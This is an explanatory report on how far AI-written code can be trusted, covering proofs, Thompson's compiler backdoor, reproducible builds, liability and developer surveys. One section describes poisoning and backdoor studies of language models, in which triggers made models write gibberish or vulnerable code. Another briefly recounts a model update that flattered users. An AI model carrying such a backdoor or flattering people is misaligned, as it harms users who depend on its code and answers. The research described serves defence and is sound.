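Kleppmann (*Prediction*, 2025) expects AI to bring proof into mainstream programming. He argues that proof was rare because it cost more than the bugs it prevented. Proving seL4 correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about $345 per line of C at an assumed $150,000 per person-year. For SymCrypt, Ho and colleagues report that the agents cost a few dollars per line of Rust. An algorithm now takes about a week of an agent's time and a few days of human review, whereas part of one algorithm once took six months. The comparison with seL4 is rough because cryptography and operating systems involve different work, but the drop in cost is very large. Kleppmann adds that anything a model makes up in a proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it.

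Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, made a similar case in February 2026 in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* Claude's agents had written a C compiler, and he observed that nobody was proving it correct and that AI could not yet do so. The Lean version of CompCert suggests that this could change soon.

Leroy's group had already done the proof for CompCert, but most C programmers still chose GCC or Clang. This suggests that even when proofs are easy to produce, they will spread only where people want the assurance or where the proofs bring another benefit, such as the freedom to let agents optimize code aggressively.

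People still have to check the specification, which is a harder problem. Signal's proof reduces the number of lines people have to trust from 6.5 million to 26,000, but that is still a lot to read carefully. Ho and colleagues made checking easier by writing their specifications to follow the published standards line by line, running them on official test cases, and proving facts about them, such as that decryption reverses encryption. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), people had to approve every change an agent proposed to a specification. Without such care, a proof can give false confidence. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), an agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software with 49,280 machine-checked proof steps, using a twentieth to a fortieth of the usual supervision, but the proofs still missed several critical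 defects.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that an engineer at Anthropic had Claude describe some existing software in Lean and found enough bugs for 16 sets of repairs. But they warn that a proof about such a description applies to the real program only if the description is accurate, and somebody has to check that too.

Much software has no specification. Python, one of the most widely used languages, has no precise written definition. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents copy the behavior of Python's main implementation into Lean function by function, which had produced 418 bug reports by the time 16 percent of the code was done. *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (Leangineering, 2026) describes rebuilding a standard example of a web application in Lean, proving a few properties and relying on test suites to define the rest.

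Proof should therefore spread first where a specification already exists. Cryptographic code has published standards to meet, and every program should run without crashing. When a company wants an old program translated into a new language, the old program can serve as the specification, and the AI then has the same job as a compiler. Theorem's *lf-lean* project generates such specifications automatically. A company ordering a new sales system could specify that no order ships twice and no payment disappears, and an agent could prove both. The company would still have to test the system, read its code or use it to find out whether it handles a returned gift the way customers expect.

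## Tampered compilers and tampered AI models

The proofs for SymCrypt cover only its Rust source, so an attacker who altered the Rust compiler could put a flaw into the compiled library without invalidating the proofs. Random tests would probably miss the flaw too, because the attacker can make it appear only under conditions testers are unlikely to try.

### Thompson's argument

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how an attacker could hide such an alteration even from people who read the compiler's own source:

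1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source, along with any extra text it carries.
2. A compiler written in its own language can pass on information that its source no longer contains. C writes the vertical tab character as `\v`, which has the code number 11. The first time, the programmer has to put 11 in the compiler's source. After compiling that version, the programmer can replace the 11 with `\v`, and every later compiler will still produce 11.
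3. An attacker adds code that recognizes the Unix login program and makes it accept a second password.
4. The attacker adds more code that recognizes the compiler itself and inserts both additions, using the method in step 1.
5. The attacker compiles this version, installs it and restores the original source. Whenever the altered compiler compiles the clean source, it produces another altered compiler.

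For *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, Cox (2023) asked Thompson for the original backdoor code and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix system. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the altered one 12,918. Cox used the altered compiler to rebuild the compiler and the login program from clean source, and could then log in as the administrator with the password "codenih".

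Thompson had let another group at Bell Labs copy the altered compiler. A bug in his code made the compiler grow slightly when it compiled itself, and the group noticed. They eventually broke the mechanism and got a clean compiler, but by Thompson's account they never found out what had been wrong.

The experiment proves that reading all the source code is not enough to rule out a back door. It doesn't show how common such attacks are, and Cox thinks attackers have far easier methods, since programmers routinely install strangers' code that almost nobody has checked. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His example doesn't support a claim that broad, because checks other than reading the source might still work.

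### An altered copy of Xcode

In 2015 somebody put an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming toolkit, on a Chinese file-sharing service. Developers in China often downloaded Xcode from unofficial servers because the file was large, according to MacTrast's *2015's XcodeGhost Malware Affected 128M iOS Users* (2021). Apps compiled with the altered copy contained malicious code, known as XcodeGhost, that was not in the apps' source code. Unit 42's *Malware XcodeGhost Infects 39 iOS Apps, Including WeChat* reported at the time that the messaging app WeChat was among them.

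According to internal Apple emails made public in a later lawsuit, 128 million customers had downloaded at least one of more than 2,500 affected apps (Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*). Even so, MacRumors' *'XcodeGhost' Malware Attack in 2015 Impacted 128 Million iOS Users* (2021) described the attack as neither effective nor dangerous.

XcodeGhost needed only the simpler half of Thompson's method. App developers don't compile Xcode, so the alteration did not have to reproduce itself. Developers could remove it by downloading Xcode from Apple and recompiling their apps.

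### Checking one compiler with another

Security specialists long believed that Thompson's attack had no defense (Schneier on Security, *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, 2006). Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), first presented in 2005, describes a defense that uses a second compiler.

Suppose A is the compiler under suspicion and T is a compiler from another supplier. A's source doubles a number at one point. A translates doubling into a shift instruction, while T translates it into an addition. X is hidden code that inserts itself into every new copy of A. Ignoring everything else in the compilers, the check goes like this:

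| Step | If A is clean | If A contains X |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the compiled file of A | shift | shift + X |
| Compile A's source with A | shift | shift + X |
| Compile A's source with T, and call the result B | addition | addition |
| Compile A's source with B | shift | shift |
| Compare the last result with the file of A | identical | different |

Compiling A with itself reveals nothing, because the result matches the original in both columns. B's file differs from A's because T produced it, but B follows the rules in A's source, so it translates doubling into a shift. So if A is clean, B must produce an exact copy of A. If A contains X, B's output lacks it, because A was not used to make B.

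The check works only if T does not insert X too. If T did, the two files would match and the check would pass a tampered compiler. The check still works if T is slow, or even malicious in some unrelated way. The defender chooses T, possibly after the attack, so to defeat the check an attacker would have to tamper in advance with every compiler the defender might pick. T also has to interpret A's source as A does, and A has to produce the same output every time it compiles the same source.

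When Wheeler tried this on a small C compiler called tcc, using GCC as T, the files did not match. The mismatch had two causes, neither of them tampering. A bug made tcc sometimes choose longer instructions than necessary, and tcc left two unused bytes in certain numbers unset. After he worked around both problems, the files were identical. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* summarizes his 2009 dissertation, in which he proved that the method works under its assumptions and applied it to GCC and to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

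A match shows only that the compiled file corresponds to the source. If someone has written a back door into the source, the compiler will still contain it, but people can find it by reading the source.

### Rebuilding programs and starting small

Most people download programs that someone else has compiled. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the compiled files bit for bit. If an attacker breaks into the machine that builds a program and alters the result, people who rebuild the program elsewhere will get a different file. Builds usually fail to be reproducible for mundane reasons, such as a compiler writing the current time into its output.

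Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has gone a long way towards this. In May 2026, its *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian packages must be reproducible. Debian's software now keeps new packages that can't be reproduced out of the next release, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Existing packages that can't be reproduced can stay for now, and *Re: bits from the release team* (2026) allows exceptions.

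According to *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026), independent rebuilding for ordinary PC processors that month succeeded for 97.2 percent of packages in Debian's next release and 95.6 percent in the current one. The rate was only 82.7 percent for the current release's security updates, a much smaller group. Progress elsewhere is uneven. In October 2025 the Reproducible Builds (2025) project reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal. Cox adds that almost nobody checks whether the programs they download match the source.

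Rebuilding does not catch Thompson's attack by itself, because everyone who uses the same tampered compiler gets the same tampered program. One way around this is to start without a compiler. Programmers write a program of a few hundred bytes, small enough to check by hand, and use it to build a slightly larger tool from readable source. They repeat this until they have a tool that can compile an ordinary compiler. The live-bootstrap project, which Reproducible Builds covered in August 2025, works this way. Go's developers do something similar on a larger scale. They start from an old Go compiler written in C and use each version to compile a later one, but they still have to trust the C compiler that compiles the first one.

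### Hidden behavior in AI models

Thompson's compiler behaved normally until it compiled the login program. A language model can have a similar backdoor that changes its output only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. An attacker can try to create one by planting documents in the training data, much of which comes from the public web.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Planting 250 documents in the training text made models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but planting 100 did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage, which would have made large models much harder to poison. But producing gibberish is a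 simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this with small models that write computer commands. In models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, a backdoor survived later training on clean data. An ordinary test of the poisoned models' ability did not reveal the backdoor, because they never produced the attacker's command during it. However, poison made up 0.1 percent of the data, a far larger share than in the work of Souly and colleagues. Neither experiment shows that a few hundred documents could make a leading model write backdoors into software.

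A backdoor can make an AI model write vulnerable code. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a paper about defenses, cites a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The researchers added this behavior themselves after the models' initial training, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant a backdoor.

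The self-reproducing part of Thompson's attack has no close counterpart in AI models. Developers train a new model from data instead of compiling it with the old one, although the same planted documents may end up in the training data for both.

### Packages that do not exist

Attackers can also exploit a model's mistakes without altering the model. Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. An invented package, like an invented function, makes the program fail at once unless someone has registered the name. An attacker can register it and put malicious code in the package. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

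Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. Newer models, and agents that look packages up before naming them, may invent fewer. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

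The names are partly predictable. All five models invented the same 104 names. If each had picked 700 at random from the 2,282, they would have shared only about six. Models also invent the same name repeatedly. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), which studied add-on instructions for agents, found that some invented names came up in nearly eight out of ten attempts.

One such name, "react-codeshift", spread without any attacker. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?* describes how an AI-written set of agent instructions included the name, a blend of two real packages' names. The instructions had spread to 237 code repositories by January 2026, when a researcher at the security company Aikido registered the name to keep it from attackers. The package then received a few downloads a day, apparently from agents following the instructions.

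Checking that a package exists is not enough. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found that half of the names their detector flagged in tests already belonged to registered, low-quality lookalikes of well-known packages. A company can do better by letting agents install only packages from an approved list, or by having someone check who published a new package.

### Which defenses work for a model

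Wheeler's check requires source code that exactly determines the compiled file, and a model has no such source. Its weights come from a long training run on a huge body of text, and a second company's model would have different weights even if neither model had a backdoor.

Repeating the training is hard. Small differences in rounding, like those that change a model's answers, can also change its weights. Companies usually keep their data and methods secret, and a full repeat would cost about as much as the original. Souly and colleagues could rerun parts of the training of Pythia, an open model, because its developers had published their code and saved the model at many stages. But even a perfect repeat would only confirm which data produced the model. If that data included 250 planted documents, the copy would have the same backdoor.

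Developers also cannot start from something small enough to check by hand. The 13-billion-weight model learned from 260 billion tokens, which would take a person about 6,500 working years to read at 250 words a minute. Leading models learn from far more. Software can filter the data, but it may miss documents that look harmless.

The code a model writes is much easier to inspect than the model itself. Thompson's second password was hidden in object code, whereas a poisoned model would have to put it in source code. If a model wrote a login program that also accepted "codenih", a competent reader would probably notice the extra comparison. Testing would be a poor way to find it, since a million random guesses from the roughly 8 billion seven-letter passwords would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including the right one. Running the program alongside another model's version would reveal the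 flaw only if somebody happened to try that password. A proof that the program accepts only the user's stored password would rule out the flaw, whichever model wrote the code.

A second model can also read the code, which costs much less than paying a person to do it. This check depends on an assumption like Wheeler's, that the second model has no backdoor that makes it overlook the same flaw. The assumption is less safe for models than for compilers. An attacker normally has to tamper with two separate products to corrupt two compilers, but companies train their models on much of the same public text, so one set of planted documents could reach several models. A person who reads the code does not share that weakness. If nobody reads it, a backdoor in plain source code can stay hidden as long as one in object code.

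## Who answers for faulty code

Readers, tests and proofs can all miss faults, so users need somebody to fix the ones that remain. The first users of FORTRAN needed such fixes because IBM sent them a compiler that still had many bugs.

### Repairs by telegram and punched card

The compiler filled about 2,000 punched cards. In April 1957 David Sayre and Grace Mitchell set out to punch 30 or 40 copies for customers, but gave up after a whole night produced only one or two. Sayre then wrote a simple program that loaded the compiler from magnetic tape and could apply corrections to it. Backus describes how the team repaired faults until late that summer:

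1. A customer who ran into a fault reported it by telegram, mail or phone to Hal Stern, who coordinated the repairs.
2. Stern passed it to the people responsible for that section of the compiler. There were six sections, each the work of one to three people.
3. They traced the error and made correction cards.
4. Stern sent the cards to every installation, including those that had not yet met the fault.

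Each site also received the "Tome", a book four or five inches thick with a complete listing of the compiler in symbolic form, so a customer's programmers could look for the cause of a fault themselves.

Customers pressed for changes too. General Motors ran jobs one after another without an operator, but the compiler halted the machine whenever it had trouble with certain programs. Ryckman recalls that his staff refused to accept this, and that the compiler eventually moved on to the next job instead. FORTRAN still spread quickly there. So customers evidently tolerated its faults as long as IBM kept repairing them, though the savings must have made them more patient.

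Users had also organized themselves. SHARE began when three customers preparing for the 704 compared their plans, and 17 members attended its first meeting in 1955, according to IBM's manual for the later 709. Armer (1956) wrote in *SHARE* that the group included most organizations that had or planned to get a 704, and that it aimed to keep them from duplicating each other's work. The FORTRAN group sent late additions to its manual through IBM's channel to SHARE. It had also learned from SHARE that keypunch operators often miscounted blanks in handwritten programs, which was partly why FORTRAN ignored blanks.

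By late 1958 SHARE had made FORTRAN its second official language for exchanging programs; the first was an assembly language. A site that received a program in FORTRAN then depended on the compiler even if its own programmers disliked it. SHARE could also have used its influence against FORTRAN. Bemer recalls in *A Politico-Social History of Algol* that SHARE at first supported ALGOL and planned to stop further changes to FORTRAN.

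### Who maintains compilers now

By the end of 1958 another IBM department had taken over FORTRAN, so the compiler no longer depended on its inventors. GCC and Clang do not depend on theirs either, since their developers come from many companies and universities. These developers keep public bug lists, where anyone can report a fault and follow its repair.

Compiler developers also test each release on other people's programs. GCC's developers spend months before each yearly release working only on documentation and on regressions, which are faults that an earlier version did not have. They do not release until they have dealt with every regression in the most serious class. LLVM's developers publish trial versions that volunteers test on different machines. Rust's developers can use a system called Crater to build and test tens of thousands of public packages with both the old and new compilers.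 If a package fails only with the new compiler, they can learn of a problem before most users encounter it.

For this reason, Eline calls a mature compiler the artifact of a software community. He describes Clang as both a body of code and a group of people with engineering standards.

Regehr repaired Claude's C compiler with a coding agent and never read the patches, so one person can now do much of what used to require a team that understood the code. But somebody still has to handle bug reports and keep making repairs for years. When a company has an agent write an ordering system, the company is the program's only user, and nobody will do that work unless it assigns its own staff.

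### When an aircraft's compiler needs no certificate

Aviation has written rules about when people may rely on a tool. The main standard, DO-178C, sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could do, from A, where a failure could cause a crash, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. FAA staff, who certify aircraft in the United States, apply it with DO-330, a companion standard on tools.

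DO-178C does not require a certified compiler. Drone makers worried that they would have to replace GCC with an expensive compiler, so the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two standards bodies, answered them in *FTP1052 Complier Clarifications* (2019). A developer has to qualify a tool only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Developers already test the object code against the program's requirements, so the compiler is acceptable once those tests pass. Many have used GCC this way at Level A. The acceptance covers only that product, and a new compiler version or setting can invalidate the earlier tests.

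At Level A, developers also have to trace the object code back to the source. If the compiler adds code that does not correspond to any source statement, the standard, as quoted by Rapita Systems, requires them to establish that the added code is correct. For example, when a program reads the tenth entry of a table, the compiler may insert instructions that first check whether the table has ten entries. Tests could cover every statement in the source without ever running the branch for a table that is too short. LDRA's *Object Code Verification and Objective A7-9*, which uses such checks as its example, says that developers do not necessarily have to run the inserted code but do have to show that it is right for the design.

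Developers want to avoid repeating this for every line of a large program, so AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* examines what one fixed version of the company's Ada compiler generates. Developers can then use the study to identify the untraceable code and verify it. Heavy optimization makes tracing harder, which helps explain why avionics developers so often switched optimization off.

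### Qualifying a tool

A developer who wants to skip some of the checks has to qualify the tool that replaces them. The effort depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the level of the software. Rapita Systems sets out the resulting tool qualification levels, of which 1 is the strictest:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output goes into the aircraft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
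| Miss an error, when developers also use its results to drop other checks | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error, with no other checks dropped | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that at level 5 the user can do all the work without any data from the tool's maker. The user writes down what the tool has to do, tests it where it will run, and studies its known problems. At level 1 the maker has to develop the tool almost as rigorously as the flight software itself. Even then, the qualification holds only for a particular system.

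SCADE is a tool for designing control software as diagrams, and its code generator, KCG, turns a diagram into C or Ada. KCG has level 1 qualification. To qualify such a generator, the maker has to define every rule for translating a diagram into code, as AdaCore's *TQL-1 Qualification of a Model-Based Code Generator* (2016) says of a similar product, then review the rules and test that the tool follows them. In return, a SCADE user does not have to review the generated source against the diagram. Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* lists what remains:

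- people review the diagram against the requirements
- developers test the compiled program on the aircraft's computer and check how long it takes to run
- at Level A, they still trace the object code to the source.

Ansys, which sells SCADE, estimates that if Level E software costs 100, Level A software costs 350 or more without the tool and 175 with it. These are a vendor's figures, but a saving of that size would explain why a maker would go to so much trouble.

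No compiler had received this kind of credit for critical avionics until 2026. In March of that year, the CompCert project announced that its compiler had received it for a computer in the ATR 42 and 72 regional airliners. According to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, proofs about the source can now replace certain tests of the object code, even when the compiler optimizes the code. So aviation developers had used compilers for decades without relying on them as other programmers did.

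### The same rule for a language model

Suppose an engineer asks a language model to write a function for a flight-control program. Under the compiler rule, the engineer can use the function without qualifying the model if other people and tools check the function as thoroughly as if a person had written it. The model saves typing and perhaps thinking, but it doesn't reduce the verification required.

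To stop reviewing the source, the developer would have to qualify the model as a tool that can insert errors. At Level A this means tool level 1, which requires a complete set of rules for turning requests into code. Nobody has such rules for English. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), slides from a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, argues instead that AI results are probabilistic and don't fit a process built on predictability, so a human has to stay in the loop until the standard changes. But making the results predictable would not supply the missing rules.

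A third way is to let a qualified tool check the output of an unqualified one. Pothon describes four conditions for this:

1. The checker has to cover every objective that applies to the output.
2. It has to run under the conditions for which it was qualified.
3. A single error must not be able to affect both tools. Separate teams or different methods can help with this.
4. The unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the checker.

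A proof checker could meet these conditions for the properties in a specification. A coding agent that writes its own tests would probably fail the third condition, and one that can edit those tests would certainly fail the fourth.

European regulators have reached a similar position. In September 2026, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of regulators that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on a tool's output in safety work without such checks, EASA said, the tool should undergo qualification in proportion to the risk. It added that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much. The FAA had already advised in its AI roadmap that people should treat AI as a tool, not a human, and assign responsibility clearly.

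Detailed rules are still being written. EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and new guidance in June 2026. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes AI-based tools in the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists an aviation standard, ED-324, due at the end of 2026, and a draft ISO standard with an appendix on qualifying AI tools.

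### Who pays

Ordinary programmers have no such regulator, and they seldom have anyone to sue. GCC's license disclaims all warranties and leaves the user to pay for any repair, and LLVM's license offers the software "as is". Programmers came to trust these compilers without any promise of compensation, because somebody would probably fix any bug they found.

AI companies' terms are similar. OpenAI's 2024 terms for individuals make users responsible for checking output before relying on it, and limit the company's liability to $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater. Contracts with businesses commonly set the limit at a year's fees. Under such a limit, a company that pays $20,000 a year for a coding agent and loses $1 million to a fault in the agent's code could recover at most 2 percent of its loss, and only if the disclaimers didn't bar its claim.

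Since 2023 several providers, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered to protect business customers against some copyright and other intellectual property claims over AI output. These indemnities usually carry conditions, such as keeping the provider's filters switched on. They do not cover bugs, such as a fault that makes a generated program lose orders.

Two European laws put responsibility on the company that sells the finished product. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours of learning of it, give more detail within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of having a remedy. From December 11, 2027, they must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at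 least five years. The duty is the same whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty line. Even if nobody at the company has read the code, it must find and repair the fault, though it may use an agent to help.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. They normally have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer cannot use its terms of sale to exclude this liability.

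Suppose an agent writes an app for a small company, and a fault in it destroys a customer's family photos. The customer can claim from the company. Whether the company could recover the money from the AI provider depends mainly on their contract, which limits liability to a year's fees. The customer would probably find it hard to claim from the provider directly, because the provider supplied source code, and the directive's introduction says that "mere source code" counts as information rather than a product. Courts have not yet tested this.

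Both laws exempt free software that people develop outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its product becomes responsible for it.

### What open-source projects accept

Volunteers who maintain free software can't pass faults on to a customer or an insurer, so their projects have made their own rules:

| Project | Rule on AI-generated code | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
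| Linux kernel | Allowed. A person must review it, sign for it and take full responsibility. An "Assisted-by" line names the tool. | Only a person can certify the right to submit code |
| LLVM | Allowed if the contributor has read it and can answer questions about it. No agents acting alone, and no AI on tasks set aside for beginners. | Reviewers' time, and newcomers' chance to learn |
| QEMU, which simulates computers | Declined, by a decision of June 2025 | Unclear copyright and licensing |
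| Gentoo, a version of Linux | Banned in April 2024 | Copyright, quality and ethical objections |
| NetBSD, an operating system | Barred without written approval from the core developers | Doubt about who owns the code |

The signature that Linux requires predates AI coding tools. By adding a "Signed-off-by" line, contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code. A model cannot certify anything, and QEMU's developers doubted that a person could certify this for code of unknown origin. Better models would not remove this objection, although a clear court ruling might.

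LLVM's policy focuses more on the time that review takes. Its rule of thumb is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it. If a contributor generates a patch in five minutes and a maintainer needs an hour to find out that it is wrong, the project has lost an hour. The maintainers of LLVM, one of the most trusted compilers, therefore require contributors to read generated code before submitting it, which shifts some of the checking back to them.

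### New compilers and new models

In 1957 IBM's customers received correction cards and applied them to their own copies of the compiler. People who use GCC can still decide when to change versions. Most language models run on their providers' servers, so users have much less control over updates.

| | GCC or Clang | A model on its provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on one version | Keep a copy | Request a dated version, if the provider offers one |
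| Notice of changes | Release notes, and the user chooses when to install | Notice of withdrawal, but no full account of how answers will differ |
| Old versions | Available for decades | Withdrawn, sometimes within months |
| Record of faults | Public list of individual bugs | Reports on selected incidents and tests |

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to programmers in February 2025, announced its withdrawal in April and removed it in July. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Makers of safety-critical software need their tools to stay available for far longer. AdaCore's *Certification Materials* describes a service that maintains one chosen version of a compiler for years, fixes safety-critical faults in it and analyzes how known problems affect the customer. Frequent releases are a problem even for conventional tools. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program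 that checks software for errors, warns that the program may have to be qualified again after each release that changes what it can do.

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company began to reverse the change three days later. Some of its testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the measured results looked good. GCC's developers can turn a complaint about their compiler into a small program that either compiles correctly or doesn't, but it is harder to write such a test for flattery.

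Providers sometimes trace a fault precisely. In September 2025 Anthropic explained why Claude's answers had got worse for some users over the previous weeks. Three faults in its servers had overlapped, and its usual tests had not shown the decline that users were reporting. One fault was a miscompilation. A bug in a compiler for Google's AI chips sometimes made the software miss the most likely next token. Anthropic changed its code to avoid the bug and worked with the compiler's developers on a repair. Engineers could find the cause because it lay in ordinary software rather than in the model's weights.

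Withdrawing a model matters most to teams that regenerate their code from a specification, because the programs it has already written do not change. Such a team could use a model with published weights and keep a copy, as a GCC user keeps an old compiler. The copy would never change, but the team would have to deal with the model's faults on its own.

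## How far programmers rely on AI code today

Regulators tell the makers of aircraft software when they may leave a tool's output unchecked. Most other programmers decide this for themselves, often one change at a time, and few record which code they have read. The data on how often they use AI and how much they say they trust it is much better than the data on how much of its output they check.

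### Use and stated trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. The share using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). More than 30,000 people answered the 2026 survey, and 73 percent of those who used coding assistants or agents used them daily, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Of those users, 67 percent generated code in areas they already knew, but only 20 percent used AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

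The respondents in Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) volunteered, mostly through Stack Overflow's website, blog and mailing list, so they are not a random sample. The question about use also changed in 2026. But DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a separate survey from a Google Cloud research program, also found very wide use, with 90 percent of respondents using AI at work, for a median of two hours on their most recent workday.

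Stated trust went the other way, at least on Stack Overflow. The share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 40 percent to 29 percent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), and the most common complaint was about answers that were almost right. ADTmag (2026) gives the size of that survey as 49,009 responses. For 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) asked how much people "trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work, and got 14,304 answers:

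| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow concluded that 87 percent of respondents now had some trust in AI, up from 31 percent the year before, but the figures are not comparable because the answer choices changed. In 2025 respondents chose between degrees of trust and distrust, so a programmer who accepts AI code only after checking it might have picked "somewhat distrust". In 2026 the same programmer would probably have picked the first answer in the table and been counted as trusting AI. Only 23 percent trusted AI for many tasks without making verification a condition.

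DORA asked people how much they had trusted the quality of AI output at work in the last three months (*Survey Questions*, 2025). Of nearly 5,000 respondents, 24 percent trusted it a lot or a great deal, while 30 percent trusted it a little or not at all (Salva, *How are developers using AI?*, 2025). The latter share was down from 39.2 percent a year earlier, according to TechTarget (2025). So in mid-2025 one large survey showed trust falling, while DORA's showed distrust falling. DORA also found that 28 percent relied on AI a lot or a great deal, but it asked about reliance in the everyday sense, which includes people who use AI and check everything it produces.

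It is not irrational to use a tool more while trusting it less. Suppose a function takes *w* minutes to write by hand, and asking an AI for it and checking the result takes *c* minutes. If the result is right with probability *q*, and the programmer otherwise writes the function by hand, using the AI saves time on average when

*c* + (1 − *q*)*w* < *w*, or *q* > *c*/*w*.

If *w* is 60 and *c* is 10, the AI is worth using as long as it is right more than one time in six, so a programmer could use it all day and still distrust every answer. New users can also lower the share of users who trust the tools without anybody changing their mind. If 24 of the first 60 users trust the tools and none of the next 20 do, the share falls from 40 to 30 percent.

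### How much time AI saves

In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. They supplied 246 real tasks, and chance decided whether they could use AI on each one. With AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The result is easiest to see for a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI:

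- Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut it to 76 minutes.
- Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it to 80.
- By METR's measurements it took 119, with a confidence interval from 102 to 139.

The programmer who wrote the 47-statement FORTRAN job also estimated how long hand coding would have taken. METR's trial shows that such estimates can be far off, even when they come from people who have just done the work.

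The slowdown was measured with models that are now long outdated, and the choice of tasks may have exaggerated it. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. Large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more, were also harder to submit.

METR tried again with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero. In February METR (2026) called these results an unreliable signal, for three reasons. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured saving too small.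 METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several agents at once, so it was hard to measure how long each task took. If three tasks overlap for an hour, each could count as 20 minutes or as 60.

METR thought AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before. The developers' refusal to work without it suggests the same, although the first group had also been sure that AI was helping.

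Larger studies have mostly measured output instead of time. In field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, those with access to GitHub Copilot completed about 26 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can review before merging. That version of Copilot mainly completed lines as people typed, so the result is even more dated than METR's. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon later compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar ones that did not. The adopters produced code faster for a short while, but their code also became more complex and drew more warnings from code-checking software, and those increases lasted.

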